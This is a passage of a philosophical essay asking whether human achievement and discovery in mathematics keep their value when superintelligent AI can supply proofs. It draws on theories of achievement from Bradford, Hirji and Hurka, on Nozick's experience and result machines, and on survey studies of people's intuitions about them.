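# The value of human achievement and discovery when superintelligence already knows the answers

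## What people fear losing, and when a loss is a wrong

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Most discussion of it concerns whether people would survive, keep their jobs or share in the wealth. A separate ethical question is whether human life would still lose something of value if all of that went well, and people were safe, rich and well informed, but machines did science, art and problem-solving better than anyone. If so, would anybody have done something wrong? Philosophers long approached these questions through thought experiments. The questions became practical for mathematicians in 2026, when AI systems began to settle famous open problems faster than people could read the proofs.

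A mathematician might spend ten years on one conjecture, publishing partial results, setting her students to work on the side questions and turning down easier projects. Then one morning a colleague sends her a proof of it that an AI system found overnight and a computer has checked. Many people would say she has lost something, even though she is no poorer and now knows something she has wanted to know for a decade.

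Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, came close to that position on 6 October 2026, when the AI company OpenAI released a machine's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The news vindicated her, because she had never doubted the conjecture, although many colleagues had. But that evening she also found the paper close to unreadable without help from another AI, thought its central construction bizarre, and still suspected that a more natural proof exists.

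### Six goods that usually arrive together

In *The summer AI ate math*, Howlett (2026) describes the mathematician Terence Tao telling a congress in July that his colleagues first had to ask why they do mathematics at all. The question is hard because research usually provides several things people value at once, and the word "discovery" covers all of them. Six are worth distinguishing: the result, understanding it, the activity of finding it, being first, being needed, and belonging to a shared human project.

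The result is the answer and whatever people can do with it. The mathematician still has this, and sooner than she otherwise would. If the problem had been curing a disease, an early solution would outweigh most drawbacks.

Understanding an answer means grasping why it is right, not just knowing that it is. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, separate the two by imagining an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains. People would have its vaccine, but nobody could say why it works or carry on the work if the oracle went away. One person can give another knowledge by telling them, but understanding, they argue, requires the inquirer's own grasp. They say it includes the abilities to explain a claim, to challenge and if necessary reject it, and to keep up the skills for both without depending on a particular AI system. On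 their account, people can often still comprehend a machine's results, but heavy reliance on AI most easily erodes their ability to challenge those results and the skills they need to work independently.

Mathematicians disagree about how much of this they stand to lose. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs its residue, and concludes that the present anxiety is about the wrong loss. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, recommends in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that we preserve the human ability to understand and explore, but not preserve unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working. Our mathematician can study the machine's proof, so her understanding may only be delayed. But that depends on the machine providing something she can learn from.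 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, offers an example, repeated in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), about elliptic curves, which are a kind of cubic equation, and their rank, which measures how rich a supply of rational solutions each one has. The earlier record curve, of rank 29, came with a geometric explanation, but the newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only their equations.

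Reading a proof is different from finding one. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first responses to the October release. In it, Nicholas Williams insists that the end goal must always be human understanding, but adds that the end of an era feels sad for those who like to solve problems. People can still solve them for fun, in the old inefficient way. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire (2026) is familiar with this consolation but finds no comfort in it, partly because nobody will pay for such work.

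When a machine does a piece of work first, how much is left for people to do depends on what the work was for. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had £1 million over five years to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A model at the AI company Anthropic did it in 11 days. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard is cheerful about this. He was already 99.9 per cent sure of the theorem, so he learned almost nothing about Fermat from the machine's proof. He still has to extend Lean's shared library and write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which the machine did not use. If his aim had been to finish first, he would have had nothing left to do.

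Priority, or being first, is the good that no later effort can restore. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2026), recalls Robert Falcon Scott reaching the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen, "without the reward of priority". Lederman once dreaded losing the chance to be first, since machines could fill in the whole intellectual map, but he has changed his mind. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life any worse, because he still relieved suffering. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about: the discoverer's joy, the understanding, and the solution to a problem.

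The example is persuasive about priority taken alone, but less persuasive about the mathematician. Fleming's patients could not have asked the alien, so they still needed him even though he came second, whereas the mathematician comes second to a superintelligence that people can ask, so they do not need her.

Aaronson describes the same loss in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), where he says he doesn't expect that "I'll ever again prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it". Being needed is awkward to value because it requires someone else to lack something. Lederman counts service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, as good in itself, and accepts that a world without needed work would have lost some value. But Lederman thinks pessimists are wrong to conclude that such a world would be worse on balance. In Lederman's view,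 it would be a strange narcissism to mourn the end of disease because it deprives one of the chance to be a hero.

The last good is harder to find in any one person's life. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson 2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz points to a letter in which Archimedes predicts that later discoverers will add to his theorems. Strogatz feels that Archimedes was writing to people like him. Henry Wilton makes a similar point in the collection from Proofs and Prompts. He describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that gives their community its structure, its long-term goals and a yardstick for progress. A community could lose that resource even if each member still found something to prove.

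### Published, sealed, or there for the asking

People often speak of machines "already knowing the answers" as if this were a single condition. It covers three, and they damage different goods.

Sometimes the answer is public, as it was when OpenAI released 372 papers in October. Moshkovitz could start working through the proof the same evening, and anyone who needed the theorem could use it. But no human can now be the first to prove it, and anyone who wants to find a proof unaided has to avoid reading the published one.

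A sealed answer is one that a machine has, or could get, but does not disclose. Mathematicians faced something like this for about two weeks before the release. On 21 September OpenAI announced, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not set out the solutions. Someone working on a hard problem during those weeks could carry on, and might still be the first to publish or understand a solution, but she could no longer be confident of being the first to know it. The public, meanwhile, got no benefit from the results.

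The advisory group, a committee of senior mathematicians, disliked the arrangement. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and then asks them to release any significant results as soon as possible. Together, the requests imply that it is best if nobody runs a private model on such a problem, but that once somebody has, publishing a significant result is better than withholding it.

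The remaining possibility is that nobody has asked a machine for the answer, though one would supply it to anyone who did. Xena mentions a doctoral student who was stuck on a lemma (a small step in a longer argument) until ChatGPT produced it at the first attempt, and who then began to wonder what the point of it all was. Until the student asked, no machine had produced the lemma, so the student could still work on it and be the first to find it. But the work was no longer needed, because asking would have saved the student every further hour of it.

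Real systems only approximate this condition. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 major open problems the company gave it. A mathematician who picked one of those problems at random would have had roughly a 90% chance of picking one the model had failed to solve. A superintelligence would fail much less often, though the definition doesn't require it to be omniscient.

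### When a loss is a wrong

A loss occurs when something valuable goes missing, whereas a wrong occurs when one party, by act or omission, breaches a duty to another party who has a matching claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. For example, an employee's claim to her wages is the same thing as her employer's duty to pay them to her.

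A village baker retires and nobody takes over the shop. The villagers lose good bread and their morning meeting place, but the baker had no duty to go on baking. If the baker had instead taken payment for a month's bread and left town the next day, the baker would have wronged them, because they had a claim to the bread. Someone can also be wronged while losing almost nothing, as when a neighbour borrows a bicycle without asking and returns it undamaged before the owner notices.

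The mathematicians' grief is good evidence that they have lost something they cared about, but it is not yet evidence of a wrong. The day after OpenAI's release, the Association for Human Mathematics, a group that wants to keep mathematics a human endeavour, protested that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (AHM 2026). This objection shows a wrong only if there is a duty to leave a problem alone until its community asks for help, and Aaronson denies that there is one. He thinks open problems are there for anyone to try, including companies people dislike. The association also complains that OpenAI ignored the advisory group's request not to run private models on advanced problems. That complaint needs a further premise too, because the fact that advice is good does not oblige anyone to follow it.

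Wilton makes a different complaint, that the models learned to reason from work mathematicians had made freely available and that the companies now profit from it. The alleged duty concerns the use of other people's work, so if it exists, it would exist even if the models had never proved a theorem.

### What makes a life go well

How much people lose depends partly on what makes a life good for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the usual division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

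Hedonists hold that a person's well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. On their view, proving a theorem benefits a mathematician only through the pleasure it gives her, so she would lose nothing if she came to enjoy reading machine proofs just as much. Some hedonists, following John Stuart Mill, rank pleasures by quality as well as amount, and they could put the pleasure of hard thought near the top, but they would still hold that she benefits only from the pleasure.

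Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes better the more she gets what she wants, even if she never feels satisfied or learns that she got it. If a machine proves a conjecture, a mathematician who wanted it proved is better off, but one who wanted to be the first to prove it can no longer get what she wanted. On this view achievement matters only because people want it, so a later generation that grew up without that desire would be no worse off without achievement. The standard objection, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people want to write a great novel because they think it is a good thing to do, and wanting to do it is not what makes it good.

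Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or desire them. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS* (2024), gives a typical list of knowledge, friendship, achievement, play and aesthetic experience. He describes achievement as the exercise of human powers in meeting difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. Of the three families, only this one can count achievement as good in itself, and only in versions that include it on the list. Perfectionists have a ready reason to include it, since they think that developing and using central human capacities is good in itself. Tasioulas concludes that passive enjoyment, however pleasant, cannot fully make up for lost achievement.

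Critics find such lists élitist because they imply that a contented person who never wanted to achieve anything is missing something. One compromise holds that the listed goods benefit people only when they also enjoy or want them. The contented person would then be no worse off for lacking achievement, but a society could also shrink the loss by teaching its children not to care about achievement.

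Someone might also think that human discovery makes the world better without making any particular life better, just as the serenity of a Vermeer painting is good without being good for the painting. On that view, the end of human discovery would be a loss, but no one would be worse off for it, so it is hard to see who could have a claim against anyone.

Wherever a machine has the answer or could get it, we can therefore ask how large the loss is and who, if anyone, owes what to whom. The size of the loss does not settle the second question. A generation could lose most of what made research worth doing without anyone breaking a duty to them. And a company might owe mathematicians something for the work its models learned from, even if those mathematicians ended up enjoying their subject more than ever.

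## Climbing a mountain or taking the helicopter: what makes something an achievement

How much people would lose if machines made every discovery depends on what an achievement is and where its value lies. Philosophers often introduce the question by comparing two people on the summit of Everest, one who climbed it and one who came by helicopter. Both enjoy the same view, but only the climber has achieved much. Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) gives the fullest explanation of the difference, and most later writers start from it, including those who reject it.

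### A process, a product and a struggle

For Bradford, an achievement is a process that ends in a product. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, explains that the product can be separate from the activity, like a finished novel, or the activity itself, like playing a piece of music. The process also has to be difficult for the person, and she has to bring about the product competently.

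Bradford measures difficulty by intense effort, which she treats as an exertion of the will that everyone recognises from getting out of a warm bed or following a dull lecture. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most adults, though it may be one for somebody with advanced Parkinson's disease. Conversation in one's native language is extremely complicated, but it takes no effort, so it isn't difficult. Bradford also thinks that nothing is difficult in itself, because for any hard task we can imagine an alien species that would find it easy. *On Being Difficult* (Hasko von Kriegstein, 2019) repeats this argument. A superintelligence would be like such a species, but a theorem it proved easily would be as hard as ever for a human working unaided.

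Requiring competence means that lucky successes don't count as achievements. A researcher who stumbles on a cure for cancer without realising what she is doing helps many people, but the cure isn't her achievement. For Bradford, competence is roughly knowing what you are doing, which she takes to mean having enough justified true beliefs about the activity. She also requires "the right sort of understanding about the final product" (quoted in Epoché Magazine's *How to Drive a Car*). The reviewer of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wonders whether beliefs are the right measure, since her account seems to imply that understanding how an engine works makes someone a more competent driver.

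Bradford rejects what she calls the Simple Product View, on which an achievement is only as valuable as the end it brings about. Standing on a mountaintop has little value in itself, so on this view climbing the mountain would be no better than taking the helicopter, and the effort of the climb would be wasted. Defenders of the view can answer that the climb is itself a valuable end because it displays tenacity, strength or courage. Bradford replies that this answer already relies on the climb's difficulty.

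Better machines undermine the value of human achievement most if the Simple Product View is true. If proving theorems is valuable only for the theorems, nobody has a reason to prove one by hand once a machine can supply it sooner. Anyone who thinks people would still have a reason must think the process has some value.

Bradford compares two novelists, Smith and Jones, who write equally good novels. Smith has the usual mixture of frustrating and productive days. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agonising. Bradford judges Jones's achievement the greater, and since the books are equally good, she credits the difference to the difficulty. Her explanation is perfectionist. Making an effort exercises the will, which she takes to be a central human capacity, and acting competently exercises reason. She thinks will and reason are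 worth more when they work together towards one product than when they are exercised separately, so nobody could get the same value by doing one task that took only determination and then another that took only thought.

A good product can add to the value of an achievement, but for Bradford this extra value is separate from the achievement's essential value, which comes from the features that make it an achievement. Her theory is therefore very egalitarian, since a child's solution to a simple equation can have as much essential value as a mathematician's new proof if they try equally hard.

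### How hard, and for whom

Bradford does not define effort. Von Kriegstein's *Effort and Achievement* (2017) argues that the word covers two quantities. Absolute effort is the total physical and mental resources a person uses, and percentage effort is the share of her available resources that she uses. For example, a billionaire who gives $31 million, 1 per cent of his fortune, to a political campaign makes a larger absolute effort than someone who gives $2,500, but a much smaller percentage effort if the $2,500 is half of all that person owns. Von Kriegstein thinks percentage effort bears more directly on achievement. A third-grader who swims 1,000 metres may use no more energy than the Olympic champion Michael Phelps would, but she comes much closer to her limit.

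Von Kriegstein holds that effort adds nothing to an achievement if the person herself believes it makes no positive difference to her chances of success, as when she persists with a method after deciding that it cannot work. Suppose a mathematician wants a conjecture proved, and believes that a machine will prove it tonight whatever she does. She believes that today's work doesn't improve the chances of a proof, so it can't add to any achievement. If she instead wants to prove it herself, no machine can reach that goal for her, and all her effort counts. She can achieve as much as she ever could, but only if she cares about doing the proof as well as having the result.

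In the later paper, von Kriegstein argues that talent matters as well as effort. An amateur footballer may try as hard as Lionel Messi, but Messi achieves more, partly because what he does is more difficult. Bradford could point to Messi's years of training, but there are semi-professionals who trained just as hard and are still mediocre. Von Kriegstein calls Bradford's view "oddly egalitarian" and proposes a second kind of difficulty, which is a low probability of success for some broad class of people, such as adults of average ability. Olympic dives differ in difficulty even when they all take a diver's full concentration. Lugging furniture downstairs is hard work but isn't difficult in this second sense. The same is true of doing a page of sums by hand instead of with a calculator, which the philosopher Douglas Portmore describes as just more tedious.

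Even when a superintelligence can do both, proving theorems by hand differs from doing sums by hand, because an ordinary adult with a pencil would get the sums right but would almost certainly fail to find the proof. Getting a proof is easy for people who can consult a superintelligence, but it seems fairer to compare a mathematician who works without one with others who do the same.

### The poets and the violinist

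Sukaina Hirji agrees with Bradford that an achievement can be valuable without a valuable product, but denies that more difficulty always means more value. Her counterexample comes from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own*. William and Judith are brother and sister in Elizabethan England, equally talented and passionate about writing. William goes to grammar school and is then free to explore the theatre in London. Judith does household chores, pieces together an education from her brother's books, and has to marry against her will. He writes some of the classics of Western literature, and she writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper.

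If Judith struggled harder than William, then on Bradford's account her achievement has more essential value than his, and more even than the better poems she would have written in an easier life. Hirji finds this hard to accept, especially from a perfectionist, because the tragedy of Judith's story seems to be that she never became the poet she could have been.

Bradford can reply that William's achievement is greater in other respects, since his poems have delighted readers for generations, and that our intuitions are a poor guide to which kind of value we are responding to. She can also ask us to reconsider how much Judith achieved by writing anything at all in the face of humiliation and ridicule. These replies have some force, but they don't help with a version in which brother and sister make exactly the same effort. Hirji points out that their achievements would still differ, because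 William struggled with the poems and Judith struggled mostly to be able to write at all. The same distinction weakens the story of the two novelists, because Jones's bereavement made it harder for him to write but isn't part of what makes writing a novel difficult.

The other counterexample is a violin virtuoso who plays one of Paganini's caprices flawlessly and without effort. Bradford concludes that this isn't an achievement for him, although we may call it an achievement in a general sense, because most talented violinists would find it difficult. Von Kriegstein objects that the virtuoso was the one playing, so if it wasn't an achievement for him, nobody achieved anything. Bradford might then say that the virtuoso's achievement was the years of practice. Hirji responds with a case in which the virtuoso injures his wrist just before the concert. He has practised just as much, but has achieved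 less than if he had performed. For Hirji, the ease of the performance is part of the achievement, because it shows how fully the virtuoso has developed his musical ability.

A defender of effort could make a better case by questioning whether the violinist really made none. Athletes in a state of "flow" describe their performances as effortless while working at the limit of their strength. Von Kriegstein argues that these athletes make enormous efforts but don't have to force themselves to keep going, because they aren't tempted to stop. The violinist may be making the same kind of effort when he plays the caprice. This argument would let many virtuosos' performances count as achievements, but it wouldn't help with the poet imagined in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration and hardly practises. A defender of effort would have to say that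 we admire her ability and mistake it for an achievement, which is how von Kriegstein explains our admiration for students who do well without working.

Hirji proposes replacing difficulty with the condition that the activity test the limit of one of the person's central capacities. These would include practical and theoretical reason, creativity, physical ability and probably the will. Judith's achievement is then great as an exercise of will and much smaller as an exercise of creativity. A drawback is that there may be no overall answer to which poet achieved more, and Hirji admits that what counts as testing a limit is vague. I would give up an overall answer in the poets' case, since Bradford's single ranking seems to get them wrong.

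### Achieving a goal and knowing a truth

Thomas Hurka (2024) treated achievement as a counterpart of knowledge. Knowing something means having a mind that matches the world, and achieving something means making the world match a goal in one's mind. On his view, neither is a kind of the other, and each needs the right link between its parts. Suppose a party guest wants to impress either Jones or Brown and sensibly talks to Jones about art. Jones is unmoved, but the guest's tone of voice happens to charm Brown. The guest acted competently and succeeded, but the success lacks the full value of an achievement because the competence did not explain it.

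Hurka defines competence by probability. A person pursues a goal competently if she chooses a means because it has the best available chance of success, or close to it, as long as that chance isn't negligible. If one of three equal favourites in an Olympic 100-metre final runs her best race and wins, that is an achievement, even though her chance was only about 30 per cent. Winning a lottery isn't an achievement, because the winner also chose the best means of winning but the chance was far too small. Hurka's definition also avoids a problem with Bradford's, which could count someone as competent for understanding each step she took, even if she had no idea that the steps would lead to her goal.

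Once a superintelligence is available, the definition has the odd consequence that a mathematician who just wants a proof is going about it incompetently if she works by hand, because asking for a proof will be by far the likeliest way to get one. Working by hand is competent if she wants to find the proof herself, so competence, like wasted effort, depends on her goal.

Hurka (2024), in a second lecture, also disagreed with Bradford about what makes one achievement better than another. He ranks achievements by their generality. An item of knowledge is more valuable the more of the world it covers and the more truths a person uses it to explain. A goal is more worth achieving the more people, places and times it involves, and the greater the number of smaller goals the person achieves as means to it. Moore (2024) points out in *Event Summary* that difficulty depends on the person's abilities,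 but generality doesn't depend on the abilities of people or machines, or on who was first.

Knowledge and achievement are distinct goods, so a person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Someone who learns a scientific law from a book gains very valuable knowledge without achieving much. Someone who works out how many blades of grass grew on a lawn a hundred years ago has done something immensely difficult but gained only trivial knowledge. If machines published every answer, people could know a great deal while achieving little.

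### When the work would have been done anyway

Bradford and Hirji ask what makes achievements valuable, and treat how much they benefit the person as a separate question. Other philosophers treat achievement as part of a person's welfare. Simon Keller holds that the more effort a goal requires, the more achieving it improves a person's welfare. Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, also counts achievement as a basic ingredient of well-being, but thinks that the achievements that matter especially are contributions, which make the world better than it would otherwise have been. An uncle who helps his nephew with homework the boy would have finished just as quickly alone has not made a contribution in this sense.

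In one of Dietz's examples, the gods let Sisyphus's boulder stay at the top of the hill, where it will help to build a temple. They also send Heracles, who could easily push it up himself. If Sisyphus keeps pushing, the temple gets a stone it would have got anyway, and he saves Heracles little effort.

This is the closest any of these writers comes to thinking that someone else's greater skill can cancel an achievement. But Sisyphus still gets the boulder up the hill by his own hard work, and Dietz accepts that achievements without a valuable product also make a life better. Heracles deprives Sisyphus only of the contribution. The standard for contributing is also strict. When rival research groups are close to the same result, the winners make a difference only by reaching it a few months sooner. If a superintelligence were available, people might not be able to speed up a result even by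 that much.

### One proof, found four ways

Suppose our mathematician ends up with the same proof in four different ways and understands it equally well each time. Her knowledge is then the same in every case, and on the Simple Product View all four are equally good.

In the simplest case, she finds the proof alone after three years. Bradford would call this an achievement because it was difficult and she knew what she was doing. Von Kriegstein could add that most people would have failed, and Hirji that it tested the limits of her reason and creativity. For Hurka, it matters that she proved many smaller results as means to the larger one. She would still have done everything these four accounts require if an AI company had a sealed copy of the proof on its server. Only the answer to Dietz's question, whether she made a contribution, could change, depending on whether the company was ever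 going to release its copy.

Next, she works with a human co-author, and each of them proves half of the lemmas. On Bradford's account, sharing the work reduces her achievement only if she makes less effort than she would have alone. But if she never understands her colleague's half, it is hard to say that she competently brought about the whole proof. Hurka thinks cooperation can add value, because people who work together towards a common end are aiming at something beyond themselves. He suggests it may be better still if she tries to influence how her colleague works, rather than just adding her half to his.

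The accounts differ most when a mathematician gets hints from an AI. For Bradford, a hint makes her proof less of an achievement to the extent that it saves her effort, unless she puts that effort into proving something harder. On Hirji's account, it matters what the hint was. One that spares her a month of searching through old journals is like relieving Judith of the housework, and might let her achieve more. One that gives her the only new idea in the proof removes the part that would have tested her creativity, even if she still has a year of hard work ahead. Hurka's measure depends on the structure of the work and on how many steps in the proof were still goals she achieved herself.

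In the last case, the AI finds the proof while she watches. She is now like the passenger in the helicopter, and on all of these accounts the proof is not her achievement. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly compares writing a dissertation with getting the same knowledge from a magic pill. But following a machine's proof can be very difficult, as Moshkovitz found with the Unique Games Conjecture, and if she comes to understand it through her own skill and effort, that understanding is an achievement.

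If she asked the AI for the proof herself, Bradford would see no achievement in that, because asking isn't difficult. But by Hurka's definition she has achieved something, because she chose the best available means to her goal and that choice is why she succeeded. The achievement is very small, since she achieved almost nothing else as a means to her goal. If she had asked for a cure for cancer, the number of people it helped would seem to make her achievement more valuable, which looks too generous to someone who only typed a question.

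In all four cases, what she achieves depends on what she did and what the AI did for her. The AI's far greater skill at mathematics makes no difference by itself, and Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion about the game of Go. But a better mathematician can still stop her from achieving something by finding the proof first. If an AI publishes it in her third year, she may give up without achieving what she set out to do.

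A theory that puts all the value in exercising will and reason has trouble explaining why this would matter, because the mathematician exercised both for nearly three years. Von Kriegstein (2024) makes this kind of objection to one form of perfectionism, arguing that it is not sensitive enough to the difference between success and failure. Hurka's view explains this better. He thinks competence is valuable even without success, and tends to think it is worth more than success without competence. He also thinks the two together are worth still more when the competence explains the success. On his view, she would keep much of the value of her three years but lose the value of having succeeded through her own skill.

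An AI's greater skill can also affect whether she ought to start. If she were looking for a cure and insisted on finding it herself when a machine could supply it tomorrow, patients would suffer for three years for the sake of her achievement. Nobody suffers if a climber refuses the helicopter, because nobody needs the climber on the summit. Many problems in pure mathematics are more like the summit than the cure, so she could reasonably go on working on them by hand. But if nobody is waiting for the answer, her work was never going to make much of a contribution in Dietz's sense, even before machines could do it.

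## Nozick's machines: being given the experience, the character or the result

The difference between the climber and the helicopter passenger matters only if doing something oneself has value apart from how it feels and what comes of it. The best-known argument that it does comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagined machines that would give people experiences, a character or results. Later discussion has mostly been about the experience machine, but the result machine is far closer to a superintelligence that does people's science for them.

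### Three machines

The passage is only four paragraphs long, but according to *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) it has become perhaps the most widely discussed part of the book. It follows a discussion of animals in a chapter on the moral limits to what people may do to others. Nozick wants to know whether a creature's feelings are the only thing that limits how we may treat it, so he asks whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel "from the inside".

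In Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), neuropsychologists can stimulate a woman's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She picks two years' worth of experiences at a time from a large library, and comes out briefly to choose the next batch. In the tank she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so she needn't stay out to look after them.

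Nozick thinks we would not use this machine, and he gives three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, and often we want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. He asks why we want to do them rather than only experience them, but leaves the question open. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, neither kind nor unkind, so he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the tank confines people to a reality that other people have made, but many want to stay open to contact with something deeper.

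He then imagines a transformation machine, which turns someone into whatever sort of person she would like to be, as long as she remains herself. She could become courageous and witty and then get into the tank. Nozick is sure that nobody would want this either, even if the tank supplied only the experiences that a courageous and witty person could have. So something must matter to us besides our experiences and our character.

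Perhaps we also want to make a difference in the world. To test this, Nozick imagines the result machine, which produces "any result you would produce" and adds a person's share to any joint project. If a person would have written a great novel, the machine produces it and people can read it, but she never writes it herself.

Nozick spends one sentence on the result machine and says that he won't pursue the details. He doesn't say that we would refuse to use it. He finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all the machines. He suggests that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality, and that no machine can do this for us.

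### A real result that she did not produce

The mathematician who has spent ten years on one conjecture could switch on the result machine at her desk, without entering a tank, and it would print the proof she would eventually have found. She would know where the proof came from, and it would be correct and useful to other people. She couldn't complain that she was living in an illusion, only that she hadn't found the proof herself.

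She would even keep some of the contact with reality that Nozick thought we want. In *The Examined Life* (1989), his second discussion of the experience machine, he says this contact includes exploring reality, responding to it, altering it and creating something new ourselves. She responds to reality, and perhaps explores it, by reading and understanding the proof, but she has not created anything.

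If someone used all three machines together, she would have the character of a great mathematician and a vivid experience of finding the proof, and the proof would really exist. Her beliefs about the mathematics would be true. She would be wrong only in thinking that she had found the proof.

A superintelligence would give a mathematician less than Nozick's result machine would, because it gives the same proof to anyone who asks, including proofs that no one asking could have found. The result machine gives her only what she would have produced herself, so its output depends on her talent, her taste and the problems she cares about, and a lazier mathematician would get less from it.

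Most people would be happy to let a result machine do their tax returns, because they only want the result. Nozick also allowed that a short spell in the experience machine might be harmless or even useful. He worried about people spending their whole lives there. The result machine is disturbing when it does everything, or when it does the one thing that someone has built her life around. Even then, she might have good reason to use it if other people needed the result, such as a cure.

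Nozick gives no argument that doing something is worth more than having the result, though he mentions a connection with causal accounts of knowledge. On those accounts, a person knows something only if the fact has caused her belief in the right way. Hurka's parallel between knowledge and achievement suggests what the connection might be, since he holds that achievement also requires the right link between a person and her result. The result machine gives her exactly what she would have produced, without her producing it.

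### What people choose

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism. The machine would give people more pleasure than real life, so hedonists have to say that plugging in would be better for them, leaving aside duties to others. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) sets out the opposing argument that the vast majority of reasonable people would still prefer reality, and that the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. Researchers can test the first claim by asking people.

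Most philosophers say they would refuse. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77 per cent of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter the machine and 13 per cent said they would. Students answer similarly. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed four first-year marketing and philosophy classes, and 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's own scenario (84 per cent) preferred reality.

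When the students explained their answers, though, many seemed to have refused a different machine from the one in the story. About a third of those who chose reality rejected some part of the set-up, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. People who do this may worry, for example, that the machine will break down, although in the story it works. Some students cited their responsibilities to others, and 9 per cent disliked having to come out every two years. Weijers also discounted the answers of people who found the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably calls this unfair, because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

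Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Guido Löhr (2019) found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople who did. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The philosophers' answers were also only slightly more consistent across versions of the story than the laypeople's.

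Even people who accept the whole set-up may be influenced by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey. They could swap for free, but only about 10 per cent did, although many must have got the one they liked less. Getting into the tank means giving up the only life one knows, so this bias would make people more likely to refuse.

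Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave groups of about 24 students different descriptions of real life. The share who chose to stay in the machine was 87 per cent when real life meant a maximum-security prison, half when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 59 per cent when students learned only that it was nothing like the life they knew.

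De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to leave the life they have, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still explains the refusals by status quo bias, together with risk aversion. But *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that the reversed story makes the machine the status quo, so the bias remains and now favours staying there.

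Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will forget having chosen. Of the 77 students asked what would be best for Boris himself, 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's own story. Weijers's later slides, *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), break down the increase. About 16 points came from tidying up the scenario, 12 from choosing for a stranger and 12 from making neither life the status quo.

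Weijers changed one detail of the story that bears on whether people care about doing things themselves. In an earlier version, students read that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions" and faced tough situations, and 75 out of 124 (60 per cent) chose the machine for Boris. The later version said that it only felt that way, "although you didn't really do these things". Support for the machine fell by about 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The students may not have cared much whether Boris was really doing anything, or they may have missed the changed sentence in a long story.

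Some of what looks like bias may be reasonable attachment to other people. The philosopher Basil Smith (2011) made this objection to De Brigard, whose students would have had to leave everyone they knew. Weijers later asked 140 American adults about a version of the choice, and 42 per cent said it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine. Of another 101 people, who read that their family and friends were all in machines of their own, 68 per cent said the same. Many people, then, value the real world largely because the people they love are in it.

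Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) asked people about pills as well as Nozick's experience machine. About 70 per cent rejected the machine, but 53 per cent would take an "experience pill", which makes life feel much better without changing how the world looks. The BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024) reports that 89 per cent would take a "functioning pill", which improves a person's overall functioning. Hindriks thinks these results fit Nozick's view quite well, since the most popular option keeps people in the closest contact with reality. A person who takes the functioning pill still does everything herself, only better, so a superintelligence that taught mathematicians would be more like that pill than like the result machine.

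### The hedonist's reply

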